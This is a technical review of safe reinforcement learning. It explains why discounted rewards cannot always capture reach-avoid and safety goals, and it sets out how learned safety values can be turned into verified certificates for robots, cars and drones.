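Suppose arrival earns a reward of 1, with γ = 0.99, p = 0.9 and q = 0.001. The gamble scores 0.891 and waiting scores 0.089, although waiting always succeeds. Waiting scores higher only if γ is above 1/(1 + q/9), or about 0.99989. If q is one in a million, γ must be above 0.9999998. For any γ below 1, the gamble scores higher when q is small enough, and the designer does not know q.

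A more elaborate reward would not help. The proof covers every reward, including one that depends on the whole history:

1. Set p = 1 and q = 0. The gamble now always succeeds and waiting never does, so a correct reward must score the gamble higher by some amount ε.
2. Discounting limits what late rewards can add. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything from some step t onward adds at most ε/2 to any score. For ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, t is 528.
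3. Raise q above zero, but keep it so small that the agent is almost certainly still in the waiting room at step t. The score for waiting can rise by little more than ε/2, so the gamble stays ahead.
4. Lower p below 1, by too little to change the order. The gamble still scores higher, but now it sometimes fails, while waiting always succeeds.

The reward stays fixed while p and q change, because a designer who does not know these probabilities cannot adjust the reward to them. A designer who knew them could choose a high enough γ. The theorem therefore rules out a method that works without knowing the probabilities, but any particular system may still have a suitable reward. Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof covers safety.

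They also review methods that do guarantee the best policy if the discount factor, or a similar parameter, is above some threshold. The threshold again depends on the unknown probabilities, and one common practice is to pick a large default value without knowing whether it is above the threshold.

Adding a deadline changes the task to one that a sum can express, but the difficulty remains. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.001, waiting is more likely to succeed than the gamble only if the agent has at least 2,303 steps. With a deadline of 1,000 steps, the gamble is the best policy, and it correctly scores higher under Hoshino and Nakahira's sum. A designer who wants eventual success must still choose a long enough deadline, which again requires some idea of q.

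### Nearly optimal policies

Learning programs seldom find the exact optimum, so a useful translation should also turn a nearly optimal discounted score into a nearly optimal probability of success. Alur and colleagues prove that no translation can do this for safety, even one that adds states and actions to the system. (The proof assumes that each step of the new system uses at most one step of the original.)

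The reason is that a slight change in a probability can completely change the best policy for staying safe forever. For example, suppose an operator can leave a machine running or switch it to another mode. If left running, the machine stays safe with probability p at each step. Switching causes a failure with probability p and otherwise makes the machine safe forever.

If p = 1, the operator should leave the machine running, because switching always causes a failure. If p = 0.999999, a machine left running is certain to fail eventually, so the best policy is to switch at once for a one-in-a-million chance of permanent safety. But this policy always fails if p is 1. Alur and colleagues use a two-action example with the same property.

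For a fixed γ, a small enough change in the probabilities changes every policy's discounted score only slightly, so the best policy for one system is nearly the best for a very similar one. If a translation preserved near-optimality, the safest policy for one system would also have to be nearly the safest for a very similar one, but the example shows that it may not be.

### No fixed number of samples is enough

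For discounted rewards, some algorithms come with a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. After a number of samples that depends only on the size of the problem and the precision required, the learned policy is within ε of the best score with probability at least 1 − δ. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines which goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL) allow such a guarantee. LTL is a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid obstacles" and "eventually reach the dock".

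An agent with two buttons illustrates the problem. Pressing one takes it to a good state with probability p, and pressing the other takes it to a bad state with the same probability. Otherwise, a press does nothing. Both states are permanent, and the agent does not know which button is which. Until a press has some effect, it can only guess.

To be right with probability at least 1 − δ, an algorithm needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.05, this comes to:

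| p | Minimum number of samples |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 |
| 0.000001 | 2.3 million |

No fixed number of samples is enough for every value of p. Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this example and found that the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

A discounted objective avoids the problem because it gives late events almost no weight. At p = 0.000001 and γ = 0.99, with a reward of 1 for reaching the good state, the right button is worth about 0.0001 and the wrong one 0. An algorithm that picks the wrong button is therefore within about 0.0001 of the best discounted score, and its PAC guarantee holds, even though its probability of reaching the good state is 0 instead of 1.

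Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal allows a PAC guarantee exactly when a fixed number of initial steps is always enough to determine whether a trajectory satisfies it. For example, the guarantee is possible for reaching a target within 1,000 steps without failing, but not for reaching it eventually. To prove that goals with a fixed horizon are learnable, they rewrite each one as an undiscounted sum of rewards in a system with a larger state. Hoshino and Nakahira use the same kind of rewriting.

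Alur and colleagues independently prove that no PAC guarantee is possible for safety without a deadline. For example, one action may be perfectly safe while another has a one-in-ten-million chance of failure at each step. A program that takes a million samples of the second action has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, so it usually cannot tell the two apart. A robot that makes 50 decisions per second would fail about every 56 hours if it used the second action.

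Extra information can restore the guarantee. For example, a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities limits how long a rare transition can go unobserved. Another option is an algorithm that reports how far its policy might be from the best, but Yang and colleagues warn that the reported gap can be as large as 1, which gives no information about the policy.

### Exact optimality in the limit

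An algorithm can still find the best policy if it is allowed to run forever. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, do this by guessing the missing lower bound on nonzero transition probabilities and repeatedly reducing the guess. In stage k, the guess is 1/2ᵏ. Their algorithm also uses 1/2ᵏ as the allowed shortfall from the best policy and as the allowed probability of exceeding that shortfall.

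Each stage has three parts:

1. The algorithm simulates the system many times, counts the transitions and calculates cautious estimates of their probabilities.
2. It computes a lower and an upper bound on each state's best probability of reaching the target.
3. It chooses a policy based on the upper bounds.

The upper bounds start at 1 and can stay too high in groups of states where the agent can circle forever. Each state's bound can remain at 1 because the next state's bound is also 1, much as a wrong value can satisfy the undiscounted reach-avoid equation for a robot standing still. The algorithm therefore merges such a group into one state and assigns a value of 0 to staying there if the group contains no target. In a small example from the paper, merging lowers the upper bound at the start from 1 to the correct value of 0.5.

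Merging is correct only if the algorithm has not missed a way out of the group. In stage 10, the algorithm guesses that every exit has a probability of at least 1/1,024. If that guess is right, trying an action 4,714 times without seeing an exit gives 99 per cent confidence that the action has none.

After enough stages, the guess is below the smallest true probability, so the PAC guarantee applies. Later, the allowed distance from the best policy becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within that distance must be optimal. The permitted failure probabilities, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, have a finite sum. With probability 1, therefore, only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy the algorithm produces is optimal.

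This does not contradict the impossibility results, because the algorithm never identifies that stage. Palasamudram and colleagues give a worst-case lower bound on the gap between policies, but the bound can be tiny. For a system with 5 states, 2 actions and probabilities in multiples of 0.1, it is about 10⁻²⁹, and the allowed distance does not become that small until stage 97.

The experiments went much faster. On nine standard benchmarks, using a version adjusted for practical use, the policy's success probability settled at a median of stage 2. On the Dining Philosophers benchmark, though, the upper and lower bounds began to converge only around stage 16. The program had found an optimal policy long before the bounds could show that it was optimal. The Zeroconf benchmark did not test the policy, because the best possible probability of success there is 0 and every policy achieves it.

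### Averages instead of discounted sums

The long-run average reward per step counts a late success as much as an early one. Alur and colleagues use a reward that is 0 until the system first reaches the target and 1 at every step afterwards. On an endless trajectory, the average tends to 1 if the system ever reaches the target and stays at 0 otherwise, so its expected long-run value is the probability of success. Omidi and colleagues' average-reward result uses the same idea.

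This reward requires memory of whether the system has arrived. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) shows that average rewards without memory are not enough in general. In its example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that visits once and then stays at home has the same long-run average as one that always stays at home, because a single visit does not change an average over infinitely many steps.

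Le and colleagues solve this with a reward machine, a reward rule with a finite memory. In the petrol example, the machine records whether there have been no visits, one visit or more than one, and gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is one. They prove that a suitable machine can be built for every LTL goal, and for the wider class of ω-regular goals, without knowing the transition probabilities. This answered a question that Alur and colleagues had left open.

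To learn from these average rewards, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1. In the waiting-room example, γ eventually passes the unknown threshold of 1/(1 + q/9). The success probability of their learned policies converges to the best possible, but they get no PAC guarantee, because long-run averages can jump in the same way as safety probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that this method doesn't indicate when good policies will appear, and that their own guarantee, that every policy from some stage on is optimal, is stronger.

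### When a reward can represent a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly when Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis holds, meaning that a goal can be expressed as maximising an expected sum of rewards. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories.

Four of the conditions come from the decision theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The preferences must cover every pair of options and contain no cycles. Mixing the same third option into two gambles must not change which one is better. If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C must be as good as B.

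These conditions guarantee a utility u for every history, such that the better gamble has the higher average utility. They also guarantee a reward, namely the change in utility at each step, but it may depend on the whole history. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, requires a fifth condition. Each transition t must have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, such that adding t in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). Then

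u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where h is the history that follows t. This is a sum of rewards with a discount that can vary from one transition to the next.

A reach-avoid task passes this test if success has a utility of 1 and anything else 0:

- **Entering the target:** r(t) = 1 and γ(t) = 0, because nothing afterwards can undo the success.
- **Entering the failure set:** r(t) = 0 and γ(t) = 0, because nothing afterwards can undo the failure.
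- **Any other transition:** r(t) = 0 and γ(t) = 1, because the outcome depends entirely on what follows.

A Markov reward can represent reach-avoid success even without a deadline. The theorem of Alur and colleagues does not apply here because it assumes a discount factor below 1.

The margin version of the safety objective fails the test because no single value of γ(t) works for all possible futures. If a transition with a safety margin of 1 comes before two possible futures whose lowest margins are 2 and 5, both trajectories have a payoff of 1, so γ(t) would have to be 0. If the same transition comes before futures whose lowest margins are −3 and −1, it changes neither payoff, so γ(t) would have to be 1.

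A larger state fixes this too. If the state includes the lowest margin so far, the reward can be the change in that margin. On trajectory A, the lowest margin so far is 3, 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the rewards are 3, −2, −1.5 and 0, which add up to the correct safety payoff of −0.5. With γ = 0.8, the same rewards add up to 0.44, so the failed trajectory gets a positive score. For the reach-avoid payoff, the state must also include the best result so far, which goes from −3 to −2, −1 and −0.5 on trajectory A. The rewards are then −3, 1, 1 and 0.5. If outcomes are random, maximising such a sum maximises the average margin, which can be high despite rare failures.

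The differences between the cumulative and reach-avoid objectives therefore have separate causes:

| Difference | Cause | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability uses a maximum over arrival times, not a sum | Form only | A reward of 1 on first arrival |
| Late success scores less than early success | Discounting | γ = 1 until arrival or failure |
| Rewards after arrival or failure still count | State design | No movement after entering either set |
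| The best action depends on the time left | Horizon | The time left as part of the state |
| The payoff depends on the lowest margin | State design | The lowest margin and best result so far as part of the state |

### Goals that no single reward covers

Discounting sometimes helps distinguish policies. Suppose a warehouse has two rooms, each with one door to the loading dock and one to the other room, and a robot starts in one of the rooms at random. Of the four policies that fix one door per room, three always reach the dock. The fourth takes the connecting door in both rooms, so the robot goes back and forth forever.

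No discounted Markov reward can make the three successful policies equally good and the fourth worse. If all three are optimal, then both doors are optimal in both rooms, so the policy that goes back and forth is optimal too. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give an example with the same structure in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They point out that a reward can still rank all three above the fourth if the three don't have to score equally. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the dock, going straight there scores 0.99, going through the other room scores 0.98, and never arriving scores 0.

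Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that takes a known, finite environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They tried it on a grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35 per cent of the time. The acceptable policies were very cautious, with the agent taking a safe action next to the fire and relying on slips to make progress. Q-learning quickly found one of these policies when trained with the designed reward, but fell slightly short of a perfect match when trained with the usual rewards of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

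To use the procedure, the designer must know the environment and the acceptable policies in advance. Abel and colleagues prove that a single reward may not work across several environments, even if each has a suitable reward of its own. The designer in Alur and colleagues' counterexample has the same problem, since each choice of p and q gives a different environment.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter standard, under which a reward must rank all policies correctly, not just put the best one first. Their reason is that learning programs rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. By this standard, no single Markov reward can represent the goal of maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold, except in special cases such as when every policy meets the threshold. A fixed penalty therefore generally cannot reproduce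 the objective of a constrained Markov decision process.

Skalse and Abate also study modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction that a robot should always be able to return to its starting point. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can represent such a task, in this case by penalising every state from which the robot cannot return. But no single reward works in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on the environment.

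Staying inside the viability kernel is a modal task, because the kernel consists of the states from which some policy could still avoid failure. To penalise leaving the kernel, a designer must know where its edge is. The edge is obvious for Massiani and colleagues' robot on a shelf, but for a car it depends on speed, grip and distance. The safety objective does not require the designer to know the edge, because its value function changes sign there.

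## When does a learned safety value count as a certificate?

The exact safety value separates states where the system can stay safe from states where it is bound to fail. A neural network trained to approximate this value can be wrong at some states. A certificate is a function with conditions that we can check one state at a time. If the conditions hold at every state, they imply a property of whole trajectories, such as that the system never fails.

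Good test results are not enough to make a learned safety value a certificate. If a policy completes 10,000 randomly chosen episodes without failing, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent. A robot with that failure rate that runs 1,000 episodes a day would fail about twice a week.

### The exact safety value

The safety equation, V(s) = min{g(s), max over a of V(s′)}, already contains such a condition. If V(s) is zero or more, both terms in the minimum are too, so the system has not failed in s, and some action leads to a state whose value is also zero or more. The same argument applies in that state and every later one, so a policy that always picks such an action never fails.

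The argument still holds if V(s) is smaller than the right-hand side, so a certificate can be too pessimistic. The value of −50 that satisfied the equation for a permanently safe state was wrong, but it could not make an unsafe state look safe.

Errors in the other direction accumulate. If a network's value exceeds the right-hand side by up to 0.01, even the best action may lower the value by 0.01 at each step. A state with a value of 1 then has no guarantee left after 100 steps, which is two seconds for a robot that makes 50 decisions per second.

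The reach-avoid equation is a weaker basis for a certificate because a positive value can satisfy it even if the system never reaches the target, as when the robot stands still outside it. A reach-avoid certificate therefore needs a further condition that rules out waiting forever.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h does a similar job in continuous time. It is zero or more inside a set of safe states and negative outside it. The condition, as Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) give it in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, is

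∇h(x)ᵀ[f(x) + B(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here x is the state, u is the control input, and f(x) + B(x)u is the rate at which the state changes. The first term is therefore the rate at which h changes as the system moves. The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0.

With α(h) = kh for a positive constant k, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −kh. This lets h fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero. At time t, h is at least h(0)e^(−kt), which is positive if h(0) > 0, so a system that starts with positive h never leaves the set.

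For the car that can slow by 5 metres per second every second, a suitable h is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, or d − v²/10. The table gives the highest acceleration that the condition allows at 20 metres per second, with k = 1 per second.

| Distance to wall (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −5 |
| 30 | −10 | −7.5 |

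At 60 metres the car may keep its speed but not increase it, at 40 metres it must brake fully, and at 30 metres it cannot brake hard enough to satisfy the condition. Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or more, so h is a valid certificate.

The distance to the wall would not work as h on its own. At 20 metres per second, it shrinks at the same rate whatever the driver does with the pedals, so no input satisfies the condition 15 metres from the wall. Finding a valid h requires knowing the car's braking distance. More complex systems seldom have such a simple formula, and Yun and colleagues note that constructing and verifying explicit barrier functions scales poorly with the number of state variables.

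### Certifying a probability of success

If the system is random, a certificate can guarantee a probability instead. In 2023, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*. It is a function W for which larger values mean more danger, unlike the margins in this report. For a required success probability p, it must satisfy four conditions:

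- **Everywhere:** W(s) is zero or more.
- **Initial states:** W(s) is at most 1.
- **Unsafe states:** W(s) is at least 1/(1 − p).
- **Intermediate states:** in every state outside the target where W(s) is at most 1/(1 − p), the average of W after the next step is lower than W(s) by at least a fixed amount ε > 0.

For p = 0.95, W must be at least 20 in every unsafe state. W behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with at most 1 coin, plays games that lose money on average, and cannot go into debt. The chance of ever holding 20 coins is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would make the gambler's average holding exceed 1. In general, the chance of W ever reaching 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p, so the probability of failure is also at most 1 − p.

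The average of W starts at 1 or less, cannot go below zero, and falls by at least ε for every step taken before the trajectory enters the target or reaches a state where W is at least 1/(1 − p). One of these two outcomes therefore occurs with probability 1, after at most 1/ε steps on average. The second outcome has probability at most 1 − p, so the system reaches the target without failing with probability at least p.

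In the example of the robot with two routes, the short route fails one time in ten. For this route, let W be 1 at the start, 0 at the goal and w in the failed state. The average after one step is 0.1w, which must be below 1, so w must be below 10. Because w must also be at least 1/(1 − p), we can certify any p below 0.9.

For the long route, W can fall by 0.05 at each of the 20 steps. The robot never enters the failed state, so we can make W as large as we like in that state and certify any p below 1. The definition excludes p = 1 when there are unsafe states, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

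*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the idea to continuous time and to tasks in which the system must also stay in the target.

### Learning a certificate and then verifying it

Žikelić and colleagues represent both the policy and W as neural networks. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It trains an initial policy with PPO, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set.
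2. A learner adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a collection of states.
3. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If the verifier finds a violation, the algorithm adds that state to the learner's collection, makes the verifier's grid finer and returns to step 2.

The loop ends when it finds a proof or runs out of time. A timeout is inconclusive, because the policy may be good even if the algorithm found no certificate. Unreliable training in step 2 doesn't undermine the guarantee, because the algorithm accepts only networks that pass step 3.

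The verifier cannot check infinitely many states individually, so it checks a grid and allows for what could happen between the grid points. It uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, the average of W must fall by more than τK at the grid points, where

K = L_W[L_f(L_π + 1) + 1]

and L_W, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of W, the system's dynamics and the policy. With L_W = 10 and the other two equal to 1, K is 30, so a grid with τ = 0.001 requires a fall of more than 0.03 per step. For the initial and unsafe states, the verifier bounds the network's output over entire grid cells.

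The table shows the highest success probabilities that the algorithm verified within three hours. The comparison method first certifies arrival, then derives what that certificate implies about safety.

| Task | Both together | Arrival first |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | None |

These are lower bounds, so the policies may succeed more often. In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues cut the initial PPO training from 100 rounds to 20. With the policy fixed, the algorithm found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also change the policy, it verified lower bounds of 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance, but found no certificate for the pendulum. They conclude that training on a tailored reward is not enough to obtain a guarantee.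 Because the initial policies had little training, the experiment does not show whether longer training on the same reward would have produced policies the algorithm could verify.

Verified probabilities near 90 per cent are too low for many safety-critical uses, and higher ones are harder to prove. For a verified probability of p, W must rise from 1 at the initial states to 1/(1 − p) at the unsafe ones, so a higher p requires a steeper function and a finer grid. Badings, Koops and colleagues therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of W in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024). The table gives the smallest possible Lipschitz constants of W and of its logarithm if the initial and unsafe states are a distance of 1 apart.

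| p | W | Logarithm of W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 9.2 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 | 13.8 |

The condition on the expected decrease is somewhat harder to satisfy in logarithmic form, but Badings and colleagues find that the benefit of a flatter function outweighs this. They also compute tighter Lipschitz bounds and refine the grid only where that could help. Together, these changes let them verify success probabilities of up to 99.9999 per cent.

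### How often an unverified value is wrong

Hsu and colleagues measured how far a learned reach-avoid value is from a certificate by comparing the sign of the network's value in many starting states with the outcome of running the learned policy from each one.

The first two systems were simulated cars that move at constant speed and must steer into an inner circle without leaving an outer one. The third was the moon lander. The fourth was a pursuit game between two cars, in which an attacker tries to reach a target before a defender catches it.

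| System | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|
| Car that turns sharply | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns less sharply | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game | 23.3% | 6.7% |

A false success is a state from which the network predicts success but the learned policy fails. The guarantee for the exact discounted value does not apply, because both the value and the policy came from an approximate network.

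Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the network's predictions as untrusted. They simulate the learned policy from the current state and use the simulated outcome instead. For the two cars, this reduced the false-success rate to zero, with false-failure rates of 4.8 and 2.5 per cent.

The zero follows from the method rather than from experiment, because the same simulation produces both the prediction and the outcome. It carries over to a real car only if the simulator is accurate. For a deterministic system with an accurate simulator, a successful simulation is a proof for that one starting state, however poorly the network was trained.

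If there is an opponent, one simulation is not enough. In the pursuit game, Hsu and colleagues took 500 starting states from which the attacker had won in simulation against the learned defender. They then divided 50 time steps into ten intervals, let the defender take one of three steering actions in each, and tested all 59,049 sequences. If the worst sequence left the game unfinished, they ran a second round from its end point. The attacker's predicted win was wrong in 33 per cent of the states. The search did not cover every defence, because the defender had to keep the same action throughout each interval.

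### Simulating a backup plan

A simulation of a reach-avoid task can stop when the system reaches its target. A finite simulation can prove that a system stays safe forever only if it ends in a set where we already know the system can stay safe. Yun and colleagues build their certificate on this idea, starting with a small base set around a steady motion, such as driving along the centre of a lane at constant speed, and a simple controller that provably keeps the system inside it. A neural network then learns a backup policy that steers the system into the base set from further away.

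To check a state, the program simulates the backup policy for a fixed time T and computes

min{lowest safety margin on the way, margin of the base set at time T}

This is the reach-avoid payoff with the base set as the target and the arrival time fixed at T. If it is zero or more, the system can stay safe forever by following the backup policy and then the simple controller. The backup network needs no verification, because a badly trained one makes the certified set smaller but every state in the set is still safe.

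The backup policy's training objective is cumulative. The policy receives a reward of βᴺ, where β is a discount factor, if it reaches the base set safely after N steps, and zero if it fails.

A second network learns the task, and a final layer replaces each input it proposes with the nearest one that satisfies the barrier condition along the simulated backup trajectory. Yun and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is safe from every starting state in the certified set, whatever the task network proposes. They also prove that, with this layer, the network can still approximate any continuous policy that meets these constraints. The best policy within the constraints can still earn less reward than the best safe policy overall if the certified set is too small.

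They tested the method on two tasks whose reference paths leave the safe region by design. In the first, a simulated vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre while following a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side. In the second, a drone with ten state variables must stay below a 3-metre ceiling while following a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres. The table gives the tracking error in metres and the share of safe episodes, based on ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run.

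| Method | Lane error | Lane safe | Loop error | Loop safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned backup | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |
| Hand-designed backup | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 | 100% |
| Explicit barrier function | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 | 100% |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.11 | 100% | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 | 30.0% | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 | 64.2% | 10.62 | 70.0% |

The high-penalty policies also completed all 10,000 lane episodes safely, but there was no proof that they would continue to do so. On the loop, the same method produced a few failures. The learned backup's advantage over the hand-designed one comes from its larger certified set. Near the ceiling, the learned backup could recover from 69.3 per cent of the tested states, compared with 35.5 per cent for the hand-designed one.

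In Yun and colleagues' experiments, the final layer made the drone policy safe, and training with it improved tracking. When they removed the layer from the trained policy, none of the episodes were safe. When they added it only after training, every episode was safe, but the tracking error was 41 to 45 per cent higher than when they trained the policy with it.

The safety proof holds for any number of state variables. The computation needed for the most demanding simulation step grows with the cube of that number, while the computation needed for a grid grows exponentially. Training took about 13 hours on one graphics processor, and each decision takes 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two walls to the drone task raised the number of constraints from 110 to 312 but made decisions only 32 per cent slower.

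The guarantee does not cover the size of the certified set, which depends on how well the backup policy has learned. For the lane vehicle at 5 metres per second, the set covered 98.18 per cent of the largest possible one when the simulation was longer. A ten-variable system is too large for the same grid comparison.

### Learning failure from images

The methods so far use a known formula for the safety margin. It is hard to write one for "the wax is overheating" or "the vase is about to tip over" when a robot has only camera images. Latent safety filters learn such margins from examples. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe their three learned parts in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*:

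- An encoder compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent state.
- A dynamics model predicts how the latent state changes after each action.
- A classifier, trained on images labelled safe or unsafe, gives a number that is meant to be negative for failures. This number serves as the safety margin.

The encoder and the dynamics model together form a world model. The program learns a safety value with the usual discounted equation, but on trajectories generated by the world model. Even an exact solution would therefore certify the modeled system, not the real one.

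A margin from a classifier can also be almost the same for all safe states, because a classifier only has to separate two classes, not measure distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting safety values level off and then jump. This makes them unsuitable as barrier functions, because the barrier condition depends on how h changes from one state to the next.

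*CrossSafe*, by Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), learns one safety value for several two-armed robots. A pretrained network turns camera images and the robot's joint positions into a latent state with one entry per moving part. The safety network scores each part and combines the scores with a smooth minimum. If the value of the planned action is negative, a learned safe policy takes over for that step.

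*CrossSafe* derives its latent state from images but takes its failure labels from the simulator. The simulator computes the margin as the distance between a box around an added obstacle and a set of spheres around the robot and anything it holds.

Tabbara and colleagues trained the filter on four robots at a time and tested it on those four and a fifth. The planner had no information about the obstacle in its path.

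| | No filter | Training robots | Unseen robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |
| Tasks completed | 32.2% | 23.7% | 29.4% |
| Steps with intervention | – | 13.2% | 9.2% |

The unseen-robot column averages over five rounds, each with a different robot left out. Collisions fell for four of the robots but rose from 51.6 to 56.0 per cent for the fifth, Piper. Some of what the network learned about safety therefore carries over to new robots, but a filter that still allows collisions in 40 to 50 per cent of episodes is far from a certificate. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter has no formal guarantee.

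### What every certificate assumes

All these certificates depend on a model of how the system moves. Yun and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, available either as a formula or as a differentiable simulator. Žikelić and colleagues assume a bounded state space, known dynamics with a known Lipschitz constant, and a known noise distribution. A worst-case certificate requires a bound on the disturbance and does not cover disturbances that exceed it.

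If the model is wrong, verification can succeed even though the conclusion is false. Suppose the model assigns the robot's short route a failure probability of 0.1, but the true probability is 0.2. A value of 9.9 in the failed state still satisfies every condition in the model and certifies a success probability of 0.89, but the robot's true success probability is only 0.8.

Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrate this problem for learned models in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery area that made the car 1.5 times as fast. Existing latent filters let the car hit an obstacle. One filter measures uncertainty by how much several predictions disagree, but the predictions agreed and were all wrong.

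Cao and Bansal instead measure the difference between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next image. When recent errors are larger, they consider a wider range of latent states, and they use the lowest safety value in that range. This made the car steer away in time. On a real robot arm with delayed camera images, their method prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative.

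Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error falls outside the range. With their settings for a simulated robot arm, the theorem guarantees with 95 per cent probability that the error falls outside the range on at most 47 per cent of steps in a 100-step episode. The result covers only prediction errors, and they say the method does not formally guarantee safety.

A certificate also assumes that the policy can observe the state. Kim and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. In 20 trials, a filter with an ordinary camera and an infrared camera always lifted the pan in time. A filter with only the ordinary camera failed to prevent overheating 85 per cent of the time.

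The camera-only classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was only 63 per cent. Its overall accuracy, a more common measure, was 87 per cent because most images were safe.

In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A spill was visible but came without warning. With only a camera, the model gave a spill probability below 20 per cent to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger as well, it did so for only one such sequence.

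The encoder may discard a danger that the sensors show. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out that a filter must make the same decision in two situations with the same latent state, even if an action is safe in one and dangerous in the other. They steered a simulated ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The block was visible in the images, but the latent state of an ordinary world model did not retain it.

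The filter's threshold was set by conformal calibration, a statistical method that limits how often a filter accepts a dangerous action. The threshold was the 11th lowest danger score among 598 actions known to be dangerous. If a new dangerous action comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 possible ranks, so the filter accepts it with a probability of at most 11/599, or 1.8 per cent.

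The filter accepted 1.8 per cent of all dangerous actions in the tests, but 15.3 per cent of those that were dangerous only because of the block. The guarantee covers the average over all dangers, most of which involved the maze's walls. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter never distinguished the safe scene from the dangerous one.

A separate encoder trained only on safety labels reduced the share of accepted block dangers to 2.9 per cent. It also reduced the share of safe actions refused from 30.2 to 16.1 per cent. The calibration used random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to actions chosen by a planner for future work.

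Finally, the failure set has to contain the real harm. In the rice experiment, a spill counted as a failure only if more than five grains were visible. In *CrossSafe*, the margin covers only the added obstacle, so a policy can knock one arm against the other without lowering its safety score. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a failure with an image while the robot is in use, which helps when the user foresees a hazard that the designer did not.

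The safety objective does not account for a hazard missing from the margin, just as the cumulative objective does not account for one missing from the reward. If the designer had left out the hazard that trajectory A met at t = 2, and the margin there had been 2, A's reach-avoid payoff would have been 1, the same as B's. Verification would not reveal the mistake, because the verifier uses the same margin.

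## How can one policy be both safe and good at its task?

A policy trained only for reward may take risks to get it. Training only for safety can produce a policy that neglects its task. For example, a parked car never hits a wall, so it can score well on the safety objective without going anywhere. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, warn that a network that learns only to avoid penalties might settle in a region unrelated to the task.

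A reach-avoid policy has to reach a target, but its reach-avoid value ignores the time, energy and reward along the way. Suppose a robot has two safe routes to its dock. The fast one takes 10 steps and uses 30 units of energy, and the slow one takes 50 steps and uses 10 units. If the lowest margins on the two routes are the same, so are their values. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) points out that a policy doesn't need the highest reach-avoid value to succeed. Any value of zero or more is enough, so the designer can choose the successful policy that uses the least energy, for example.

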